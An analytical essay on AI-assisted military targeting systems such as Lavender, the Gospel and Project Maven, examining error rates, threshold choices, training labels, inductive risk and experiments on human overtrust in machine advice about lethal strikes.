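In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical rules predicted the same things, such as how students would do in training or whether prisoners would break parole. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the expert. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000 and found that the rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The rules were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 percent.

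Consistency explains much of formulas' advantage over human judges. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual clinicians who were using test scores to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The formulas generally did better than the clinicians because, although they contained only the clinicians' own habits of judgment, they applied those habits the same way every time.

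Meehl accepted that people should overrule a formula when they know a decisive fact it leaves out. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, an analyst who knows that a suspect gave his phone to his brother has reason to ignore the suspect's score. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and their overrides lose more accuracy than they gain.

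This research supports deference, and the Israeli officer who tested an AI system against analysts reported a similar result. But in most of Meehl's comparisons, the outcome eventually became known, such as whether a student passed or failed. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army stopped checking who had died in strikes on Lavender's junior targets, so it gave up its best way of finding out how often the system was wrong. Without such checks, a system trained on analysts' earlier decisions is at best like one of Goldberg's formulas. It can make the analysts' judgment more consistent, but it will also repeat any error they share, such as defining "militant" too broadly.

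### Rules written in calm

The legal version of the argument concerns commanders who might bend the rules. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that the rule of law requires states to automate law as far as they can. Law should apply the same principles to everyone, but the people who administer it are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers can write the rules at leisure while colleagues and interest groups check their work, and a machine can then apply them when the pressure is greatest. MacIntosh imagines a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears its allies will use the weapons for revenge. It could send autonomous weapons it has programmed itself.

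He also acknowledges that his argument works best if law consists of unambiguous rules. On another view, law is a continuing debate about what the rules mean and when they apply, and a machine could take over only the clearest parts, such as parking fines. Whether a strike would cause excessive harm to civilians looks more like a matter for debate. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, goes further and argues that simply following laws and other abstract rules is far more demanding than it seems.

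Some of the best evidence that a fixed standard can restrain killing comes from American drone strikes in Pakistan, though the standard involved no algorithm. In May 2013 President Obama announced that the United States would strike outside declared war zones only with near certainty that no civilians would die. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, interviewed officials who had applied the rule and concluded that it took effect about two years before the speech. They compared civilian deaths before and after that point and estimated that the rule prevented about 12 a month, or two per strike. Much else changed in Pakistan in 2011, including its relations with Washington after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, so the rule may not account for the whole decline. But the decline was large. The journalist Owen Bennett-Jones cites counts of 371 strikes before the speech,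 which killed at least 416 civilians, and 42 afterwards, which killed at most six.

A standard restrains officers only while their superiors leave it in place, as the later history of the rule shows. In March 2017, a directive from President Trump reclassified parts of Somalia as a zone of active fighting, which, according to The War Horse, left commanders there freer to order strikes. The same is true of software, since users of the Gospel could lower its confidence threshold in wartime, and whoever programmed MacIntosh's weapons calmly could later reprogram them in anger.

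Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the laws of war better than soldiers, but point out that these laws permit attacks on enemy fighters without requiring them. A soldier can let a frightened conscript run away, whereas a machine might always use all the force the law allows. Designers could program a machine to show some mercy, but they would have to decide in advance who should receive it.

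A figure in Arkin's own paper supports this worry. He cites a study of American soldiers in the Second World War in which only 15 percent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy, though 80 percent had the chance. Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to make people fight. Historians have since questioned the figure, but if it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill saved many lives, and a designer who removes emotion removes that reluctance as well as the anger.

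In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller challenges critics who reject autonomous weapons because they aren't human. He says the weapons only carry out targeting rules that people have written and don't decide anything themselves. If so, the restraint has to come from the people who write the rules.

### Killing without passion

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, a researcher on military technology, reply to this view in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They agree that soldiers in a rage have always murdered innocent people, and that the laws of war exist because individual judgment is unreliable. But they argue that many of the worst crimes in history were unemotional. In the Second Boer War, British forces organized their drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared women and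 children off the land. In the Nazi camps, guards classified prisoners by colored triangles on their uniforms. Renic and Schwarz don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide. Of their cases, the body count in Vietnam is the closest to a modern target list.

Renic and Schwarz explain how such systems weaken restraint using three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. Authorization leads people to leave moral questions to an authority. Routinization reduces the number of decisions anyone has to make. Dehumanization excludes the victims from the people to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz argue that a machine can itself supply the authorization because it seems neutral and superior, and that officers of any rank may then find it hard to challenge. This is close to the argument that algorithmic objectivity makes a choice look like a finding. They offer their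 account as an interpretation of earlier research and did not test it on operators.

Renic and Schwarz's historical cases show that removing passion is not enough to restrain killing. Leaders can put their hatred into a policy, or simply not care who dies, and calm officials can carry it out. The cases are weaker evidence that calculation makes killing worse, because a list of atrocities can't show how many people other impersonal procedures, such as the near-certainty rule, have saved. They also cite, in a note, a study by Larry Lewis which found that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan. A better way of identifying targets could have saved many of those people.

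Obama's account of the drone program supports both sides. He said "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms to remind those involved that this wasn't target practice. Routine had loosened their standards, as Renic and Schwarz would predict, and a stricter rule then tightened them.

In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz apply the same argument to the Gospel, where people still approve the targets. They write that "target expansion, not refinement" is both the purpose and the result of such systems. If they are right, a lower error rate may not mean fewer wrongful deaths.

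### Fewer errors per strike, more wrongful strikes

Suppose an army choosing targets by hand carries out 100 strikes, 20 of them wrongful because it misidentified the target. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 10 percent and finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrongful.

Wrongful strikes increase whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If an army carries out 100 strikes with an error rate of 20 percent, 20 of them are wrongful. If it carried out 1,000, it would need an error rate of 2 percent to keep the number of wrongful strikes at 20.

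So the software can judge each name more accurately than the analysts while the army kills five times as many people by mistake. Each officer is right to think his own target is less likely to be a mistake than before, and his easier conscience about that target is justified. But officers who agonized over every name would have trouble getting through 1,000 of them, so their justified calm may help make the larger campaign possible.

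Defenders of the software can answer that people decided the number of strikes. If the army had stopped at 100 strikes, the software would have cut wrongful ones from 20 to 10. This is correct, and it is the strongest form of their case, but it depends on someone limiting the number of strikes.

The example doesn't settle whether the additional strikes were justified. The larger campaign hit 900 real targets and the smaller one only 80. If the extra militants were about to kill many people, or if the alternative was a ground assault that would have killed more civilians, the larger campaign might have been the better choice. If most of them were junior men who posed little danger, the army killed many innocent people for very little benefit. Paul Lushenko, a co-author of the Pakistan study, thinks that protecting civilians in American drone strikes involved no trade-off with military necessity,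 but this may not hold in a large war.

The arithmetic also leaves out bystanders, who can die even when the target is correctly identified. And it applies the same 10 percent error rate to a list of any length. But an army usually lengthens a ranked list by accepting lower scores, and a larger share of those identifications is likely to be wrong.

### Maven in Somalia

In Somalia both the number of strikes and the harm per strike rose after the American military introduced AI. The military brought Project Maven's computer vision, which picks out objects in drone footage, to a Somali airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis by Namir Shabibi, titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* in The Intercept. The analysis uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare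 the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
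| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis does not attribute the increase to Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and according to the article, establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible" without that information.

At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher toll per strike.

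Changes in the rules could explain both increases. Trump's directive, which came nine months before Maven, removed the near-certainty requirement in the areas it covered (The Intercept, 2020). Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Amnesty International had already blamed looser rules for mistaken strikes in Somalia (The Intercept, 2019). If the near-certainty requirement saved as many lives in Pakistan as Raman and her co-authors estimate, lifting it in Somalia would have raised the toll per strike even without Maven. The two years before Maven include nine months under the looser rules, so comparing those months with the period after December 2017 would test Maven's effect more fairly.

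The records are also uneven. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the record-keeper changed partway through the period after Maven's arrival. Airwars' archived total for the campaign since 2007 is 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions. The new analysis counts at least 104 in four years, so it presumably includes some strikes that are harder to attribute to the United States. With so few strikes, a change from one in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

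Early Maven may not have been a better instrument. Manson reports that its first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the first models on Somali footage. If they do, nobody should have deferred to Maven there, and its failure would count against the judgment of the people who introduced it, not against deferring to something better. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

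In Syria in 2019, a strike went wrong even though the software seems to have detected its object correctly. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and both friends died. The commander could not tell from the detection who was in the vehicle. Without the software, the vehicle might have gone unnoticed and the men might have got home.

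The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The Somalia article includes no response from the Pentagon, but Palantir told the article's publishers that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, rejected Amnesty's findings in 2019 and said in 2020 that it was assessing allegations Airwars had submitted. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders can't easily tell whether newer versions of Maven do better.

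The military's account of when it used AI is unreliable. Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets for the February 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later cast doubt on this, saying it "did not know".

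To show that impersonal calculation restrains killing, an army would have to record what the software recommended for each possible target and what people decided. It could give analysts and the software the same cases under the same rules, without showing either the other's answers, and have independent investigators establish who the targets were. It would also have to show that the total numbers of wrongful strikes and bystander deaths fell, since both could rise even if the error rate fell. The most direct evidence would be a record of strikes that angry or hurried people wanted to carry out but called off because of the software.

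Software that looks for civilians might pass such a test more easily than software that looks for targets. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) drew on thousands of incidents to identify problems AI should solve, and it describes harm that occurred because nobody had noticed civilians in the area of fire. A false alarm from a system that searched for them would usually mean a delay or a missed target for the army, whereas a false positive on a target list can lead to an innocent person's death.

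## Which parts of a target score are choices

The number of innocent people on a target list depends on both how well the software works and where someone sets the threshold. In a hypothetical territory, software has scored all 1,000,000 adults, 20,000 of whom are fighters. From the same scores, the army could use a lenient threshold that marks 90 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of everyone else, or a strict one that marks 60 percent of the fighters and 0.2 percent of everyone else.

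| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Others wrongly marked | 19,600 | 1,960 |
| Total marked | 37,600 | 13,960 |
| Share of marked people who are fighters | 48% | 86% |

The data and scores are the same in both columns, and they don't determine which list to use. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one adds 6,000 fighters and 17,640 people who aren't fighters. Somebody has to decide whether identifying one more fighter is worth wrongly marking about three other people.

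*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that software that screens people for jobs, loans and bail consists of two algorithms. A "trainer" works through past cases and produces a "screener", which scores new people. The designers choose the past cases, the outcome to predict and the information to make available, but they have little say after that. If left-handed police officers have done as well as right-handed ones, the trainer will give handedness no weight, whatever the designers think of left-handers. So a man can get a score of 83 without anyone choosing that number. But the score only measures how closely his records resemble other records, which people chose and labelled.

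### Who counts as a fighter

The example assumed there were 20,000 fighters to find, but a real army first has to decide whom it is looking for. A "member of Hamas" could be a man in an armed unit, a man who left one five years ago, a policeman on the Hamas government's payroll, or the clerk who pays him. Whether the policeman or the clerk counts as a civilian is a legal question, which an army can't answer by collecting more phone data.

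An article from West Point's Lieber Institute points out that facial recognition can establish only who someone is. It can misidentify people, especially when cameras catch them moving, in bad light or at odd angles, as often happens in Gaza. Even a perfect match doesn't settle whether anyone may attack the person. Someone also has to decide whether a militant's flat makes the whole block a military object, and the answer can change when he moves out. The building struck at Minab still had its old label years after its use had changed.

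The definition also determines how many mistakes the system appears to make. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,960 people wrongly marked on the strict list are civil defense workers, who dig survivors out of rubble. If the army decides that they count as members, 93 percent of the list is correct instead of 86 percent, without a single name having changed. A passage of Abraham's report that Longreads (2024) reprints says that Lavender made "what are regarded as 'errors'" in about 10 percent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Whether those people were among the 10 percent depends on what the checkers regarded as an error. (The Israeli military denies using any AI system that identifies operatives, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.)

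### Training labels and "ground truth"

Training requires past cases that are already labeled. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender's developers used photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections to teach it the characteristics of known militants, and their dataset included some civil defense workers. GZERO Media cites a source who worked with the training team and similarly said that some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff aren't considered militants.

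Even a few civil defense workers labeled as militants in the training data could lead the screener to give high scores to other people who behave similarly, such as ambulance drivers. Civil defense workers drive toward bombed buildings, call one another at all hours and keep in touch with government offices. An officer who later sees an ambulance driver's score has no way of knowing that it came from mislabeled data.

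Developers call the labels that they treat as correct "ground truth", which suggests that someone checked them against the world. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* quotes the title of a paper by Florian Jaton, "We get the algorithms of our ground truths", to argue that software in the field reproduces its labelers' decisions. Maven's first labelers sorted images into 38 categories, which someone had to choose. The essay also describes an aerial picture that Israel's lawyers showed to the International Court of Justice, with a building labeled as a hospital and a figure labeled as a terrorist. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, concluded that the building was residential and stood outside the hospital's grounds. Although the picture was a court exhibit rather than training data, it shows how easily people can mistake a label for something visible in the photograph.

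Testing won't necessarily reveal such mistakes. Developers normally hold back some labeled cases, run the finished screener on them, and count how often it agrees with the labels. If they wrongly labeled civil defense workers as militants throughout, every civil defense worker the screener flags as a militant in the test counts as a success.

Designers often train software to predict a human judgment because they have no record of the thing they care about. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be the most important way for bias to enter by accident. A firm that wants good workers may train its software on the people it hired in the past, and the software will then repeat the old managers' prejudices. The Gospel likewise learned from targets that analysts had already approved.

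Past decisions also limit which cases have known answers. A firm that has never hired women has no data on how women perform there. Similarly, an army has detailed files on the men it already suspected and little on everyone else, so its examples of "ordinary civilians" may be people nobody ever checked.

### What "accuracy" measures

Several claims about accuracy are true of the lenient list in the example. The system catches 90 percent of fighters, leaves 98 percent of other people off the list, and classifies 97.8 percent of all adults correctly. A spokesman could honestly call it 98 percent accurate, even though only 48 percent of the people on its list are fighters.

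Software that marked nobody would have slightly better overall accuracy, because it would misclassify only the 20,000 fighters and classify 98 percent of adults correctly. When the people an army is looking for are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a list.

The Israeli military said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but did not specify which kind of accuracy. Lavender's 90 percent accuracy figure is the share of marked people who were correctly marked, which is what a reviewing officer most needs to know. But it doesn't measure how many militants the system missed, and it may not hold in other settings.

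Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) showed how a probability should change with the base rate, meaning the share of the population that belongs to the target group. If the army uses its strict threshold in a second territory, where only 5,000 of the 1,000,000 adults are fighters, it will mark 3,000 fighters and 1,990 other people. The share of marked people who are fighters falls from 86 to 60 percent, although the software is unchanged.

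The base rate in the training data matters too. Elkan considered it reasonable to train on equal numbers of positive and negative cases if the true proportion is unknown, as long as someone corrects the probabilities later. Without the correction, they can be far off. Suppose a system trained this way gives a man in the first territory a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The training data had one fighter for every nonfighter, but the territory has 49 nonfighters for every fighter, so his real odds are 9 to 49, or a probability of about 0.16.

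Some scores aren't probabilities. Elkan notes that one common kind of classifier usually puts cases in the right order but gives them probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. According to Fortune, Lavender's score depended on how many militant characteristics a person matched. On such a scale, a score of 95 may mean only that a man resembles militants more than someone who scores 80, but an officer could easily read it as a 95 percent chance that he is a militant.

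All these measures also depend on somebody finding out who the marked people were. Suchman's essay recounts an investigation by the journalist Azmat Khan, whose team went through more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian deaths in the war against the Islamic State. Khan found that the military had often failed to detect civilians or to investigate on the ground, and that death rates vastly exceeded its figures. An army that measures its accuracy against records like these is mostly comparing its own judgments with each other.

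### What a threshold says about the cost of mistakes

Suppose that the probability that a man is a fighter is p, and that p is a real probability. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful strike and c_FN the cost of leaving a real fighter alone, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. A strike is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. The expected cost of holding back is p × c_FN. Striking has the lower expected cost if

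(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan gives a more general version of this rule, in which correct decisions can also carry losses. When they carry none, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the losses from the two errors. If a wrongful strike is as bad as a missed fighter, the threshold is 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

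The rule also works backward, from a threshold to the values it implies. The lenient list includes 23,640 people who are not on the strict one, and about 25 percent of them are fighters. An army that prefers the lenient list is therefore acting as if missing a fighter were at least about three times as bad as wrongly striking someone. It may never have discussed this ratio, and it may not realize how few of the added people are fighters, since fighters make up 48 percent of the whole list.

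Leaving the default settings in place is also a choice. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for the highest overall accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so a developer who never weighs the two kinds of mistake has in effect treated them as equally bad. scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, can search for the cutoff that minimizes a cost, but the user has to define that cost. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* calls striking such balances a political act and not a purely technical one, and says that system designers effectively become policymakers. Critics of Israel's systems sometimes group technical flaws with choices. A list of concerns from IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, includes flawed data, a problem that better data might fix, alongside a high tolerance for error and a low threshold for identifying targets, which people chose.

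#### Why the rule can't license a strike

The cost rule helps expose an army's priorities, but it is a poor test of whether a killing is lawful or right, partly because it sets no minimum for the threshold. If commanders thought missing a fighter was more than 49 times as bad as killing the wrong person, the threshold would fall below 0.02. In the example, 2 percent of all adults are fighters, so the rule would let the army strike an adult picked at random. Commanders who had just suffered a massacre might sincerely believe this.

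Unlike the cost rule, the law protects people of doubtful status however dangerous the enemy is. It also requires soldiers to take all feasible precautions before an attack, as Human Rights Watch (2024) stresses in a briefing on Israel's digital tools. The cost rule compares only striking with not striking and leaves out the option of watching the house for another day. Even if soldiers are certain that a man is a fighter, striking him may be unlawful because he has surrendered or because there are 30 other people in the building.

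The rule lets a gain in one place make up morally for a wrongful death in another. Some people accept that, at least in war. Those who think each person has a right not to be killed will say that an innocent man on the list has a complaint, however many real fighters are also on it. Even someone willing to weigh harms this way should notice that the army decides how much each kind of error counts, while the people who might be wrongly listed have no say.

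A defender could reply that soldiers are never certain, so any policy short of never shooting implies some ratio between the two mistakes, whether or not anyone writes it down. That seems right, and it is a good reason to work the ratio out, but it doesn't show that every ratio is permissible.

#### What happens to a marked person

The right threshold also depends on what happens once someone crosses it. Even the lenient list might be a sensible place to start if an analyst merely opens a man's file, because a false positive wastes only an hour of work, but the same list would be indefensible if the air force bombs his house. An army can choose a lenient threshold for good reasons and then start using the list for something else. Abraham's sources said that officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, but they didn't say whether the army had set the threshold with that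 use in mind. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that how armies use these systems comes down to "human decisions".

### Can experts leave the values to someone else?

Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether experts can report facts and leave every value judgment to others. The dispute concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

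Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and since the evidence never completely proves one, they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. (Rudner, whose paper gives his address as a US Navy laboratory, also wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had been that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.)

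Anyone who puts a man's name on a target list has accepted the hypothesis that he is a fighter. A 90 percent success rate might be acceptable for making belt buckles, where mistakes do little harm. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes reports that the Israeli army considered Lavender's 10 percent misidentification rate tolerable. Checking names can measure that rate, but whether to tolerate it is a choice that no check can settle.

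Rudner still wanted scientists to be objective. He thought this meant, in part, being precise about the value judgments they make, and that making them unconsciously left part of the scientific method out of control. He called the picture of the scientist as cold-blooded, emotionless and impersonal "slightly juvenile", whereas B. admired Lavender for nearly the same qualities.

#### Jeffrey's vaccine

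Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child needs to be very sure that it is, while a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey can take a bigger risk. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them, and always using the strictest standard would be wrong for the monkey. If the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can make a sensible decision.

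This is an attractive model for targeting software. The system would report that a man is a fighter with probability 0.7, an analyst could decide that this justified a closer look, and a commander could decide that it didn't justify a bomb. The commander couldn't claim that the number had made the decision, because a probability of 0.7 doesn't settle whether to strike. But Jeffrey noted that someone who bets on whether the ice is thick enough can adjust his stake to his confidence, while someone who skates on it can't fall in only part of the way. Similarly, a commander who is 70 percent sure of a target still has to either bomb the house or not.

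Officers seem to have received Lavender's junior targets in the form Jeffrey warned against, as names already above a threshold. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that people who advise governments can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. A list of names is a clear case, since a name is either on it or not.

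Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of probability and does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks print the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

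Rudner's objection partly applies to the check on Lavender. If the random sample had 300 names and 90 percent were right, the true rate could, by chance, easily have been anywhere from about 87 to 93 percent. Over 37,000 names, that means roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people wrongly marked. An honest adviser could report the whole range, but one who has to give a single figure must choose, and the worse figure would be a reasonable choice if wrongful deaths matter most.

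#### Douglas's rat livers

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) made a more damaging reply to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists take risks of this kind long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumors. The study became central to American regulation. Pathologists reexamined the female rats' slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and each time they counted a different number of tumors on the same slides.

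The 1990 team had new standards that were supposed to make classification clearer, but its seven experts still disagreed and had to vote, counting four votes as a consensus. After the count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules. Douglas argues that a pathologist with a borderline slide has to consider the consequences of a mistake. If she calls every doubtful growth harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be and the public may suffer, while calling every one cancerous may make companies pay for regulation nobody needed.

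People who label training data for a targeting system have to decide who counts as a militant. Suppose a man once gave money to a Hamas charity and has a cousin in an armed unit. If the labeler calls him a militant, the system will learn to mark more people like him. If not, it will miss some people who are militants. A score of 0.7 reflects thousands of such decisions. The commander who reads it can set a strict threshold, but he can't undo those decisions, and he probably doesn't know that anyone made them.

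Douglas finds similar choices elsewhere in the research. With only 50 rats at each dose, the Dow study couldn't have detected a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in 100. Scientists therefore had to assume either that low doses were harmless or that the risk shrank with the dose. Countries that made the first assumption allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that made the second. Similarly, a targeting system's designers have to make an assumption about what a change of phone means, since it may be a sign of secrecy or of living where people constantly lose their phones.

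*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends this reasoning to machine-learning scores in general. It discusses a contest in which researchers tried, with little success, to predict how people's lives would turn out. Underestimating how predictable lives are could lead to worse policies, while overestimating it could hurt the people those policies were meant to help. The paper recommends expecting low average accuracy and consistently poor predictions for large groups of people. An army that adopts a target score assumes that membership of an armed group is easier to predict than the life outcomes in the contest.

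Douglas says that values should affect how much evidence people demand but should never count as evidence themselves. A labeler may demand more proof before calling a man a militant, because a false positive could kill him, but she may not call him one because her commander wants more targets. One safeguard is to keep people from knowing what their answer will lead to. This didn't fully work in the rat study, because the livers that had received the most dioxin were visibly damaged. An army could at least keep its labelers from knowing how many targets it needs.

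### Do algorithms make the choices easier to see?

Kleinberg and colleagues come close to arguing that a score is a better basis for a decision than a person's judgment, even with so many choices hidden in it. They agree that it would be naive and even dangerous to confuse "algorithmic" with "objective". But they think that the choices are harder to see in human judgment, and that people who build an algorithm have to spell out things that a human decision-maker can leave vague.

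They imagine a real estate company on trial for hiring too few women. The managers say they valued work experience, and the plaintiff's lawyers say this is an excuse invented afterwards. Asking the managers can't settle the question, because they may lie or may not know their own reasons. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but afterwards they insisted that the others had made no difference. If the company had used an algorithm, the lawyers could have asked for its training data and the outcome it was predicting. They could also have changed an applicant's sex and checked whether her score changed. They might have found that the company had chosen to predict first-year sales, and that predicting sales over two years would have treated women fairly at almost no cost to the business.

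An algorithm can also put a number on a conflict between two goals, and the people in charge then have to say how much of one they will give up for the other. With the invented target list, a commander who lowers the threshold from strict to lenient could see beforehand that he was adding 6,000 fighters and 17,640 other people. If he told a room of analysts to be less strict, he might make much the same trade-off without anyone knowing the numbers. The potential gains are also large. In a study of bail decisions in New York, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could in principle let judges jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

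This is a strong argument against simply preferring human judgment, but Kleinberg and colleagues attach conditions that armies rarely meet. The trainer, the screener and the training data must all be stored and open to examination. Without these safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their approach also works badly when a system changes too fast for anyone to reconstruct what it was doing on a given day. Colonel Yoav's unit, with its constant updates, may have come close to that. A company accused of discrimination can also be sued and ordered by a judge to hand over documents, while the family of a man killed by mistake usually can't even learn that he had a score.

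The accuracy of the figures in the exchange also depends on the labels. If the army has counted civil defense workers as fighters, the commander will see fewer than 17,640 mistakes and may accept terms he would otherwise have refused.

Even if an army met all these conditions, the choice would be visible mainly to whoever set the threshold. An officer lower in the chain of command could still get only a list of names. The army could change that by adding information beside each name, such as who set the threshold, when they last changed it, and how many people with similar scores turned out not to be fighters. An officer who read that three out of four such people were civilians would find it hard to believe that the software had made the decision for him.

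## Whether people follow machine advice because they think it accurate

An officer who learned that three out of four people with similar scores were civilians would have good reason to stop believing the scores. But this would change his decisions only if he had been approving names because he believed the scores. If he approved them because his army told him to, or because nobody would blame him, the information might make little difference. The view that machine outputs make a choice look like a finding assumes that people believe the outputs. Experiments on advice can test this assumption because researchers control how often the adviser is right and what people know about it.

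### Random advice in a drone task

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to play the operator of an armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, the volunteers saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were. A robot gave its own answer, the volunteers answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether their answers were right.

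The robot told the volunteers that it could process such images but might be wrong, and that the decisions were theirs. In fact its opinions were random, and it disagreed with half of their answers whether or not those answers were correct.

In Experiment 1, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 53.8 percent. Whether the robot was in the room made no difference to these results. In Experiment 2, 423 American adults did the task online. They reversed 67.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent. One of the three robots was a box with cameras that gave its answers as text. People reversed 65.1 percent of the time when it disagreed,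 almost as often as they did with the talking humanoid (67.9 percent).

Holbrook and colleagues think that people deferred mainly because they saw the robot as competent, though they don't rule out other motives for conforming. Volunteers who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. In Experiment 2, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves deferred more. The result for the text box also fits this explanation, since a text box has little of the social presence that people might obey or want to please.

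The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because people gave them after the task. Someone who had just changed four answers to agree with a robot had a reason to decide that it was good at the task.

The confidence scores also raise a problem for the first view, which requires the analyst to be convinced. In Experiment 1, volunteers who switched were 48.9 percent confident in their first answer and 48.4 percent confident in the opposite one. In Experiment 2, the confidence of those who switched rose only from 50.0 to 54.0 percent. They seem to have treated the robot as a better guesser than themselves, which is a sensible reason to switch but leaves plenty of room for doubt. Even so, their decisions about the missile mostly followed the robot. So people may follow a machine's advice about whether to kill, at least in a simulation, without being convinced that it is right.

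Volunteers were also less likely to change their minds when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to stop an intended strike than to prompt one. This slightly supports the view that calculation restrains killing, although the robot's disagreement was not based on any calculation.

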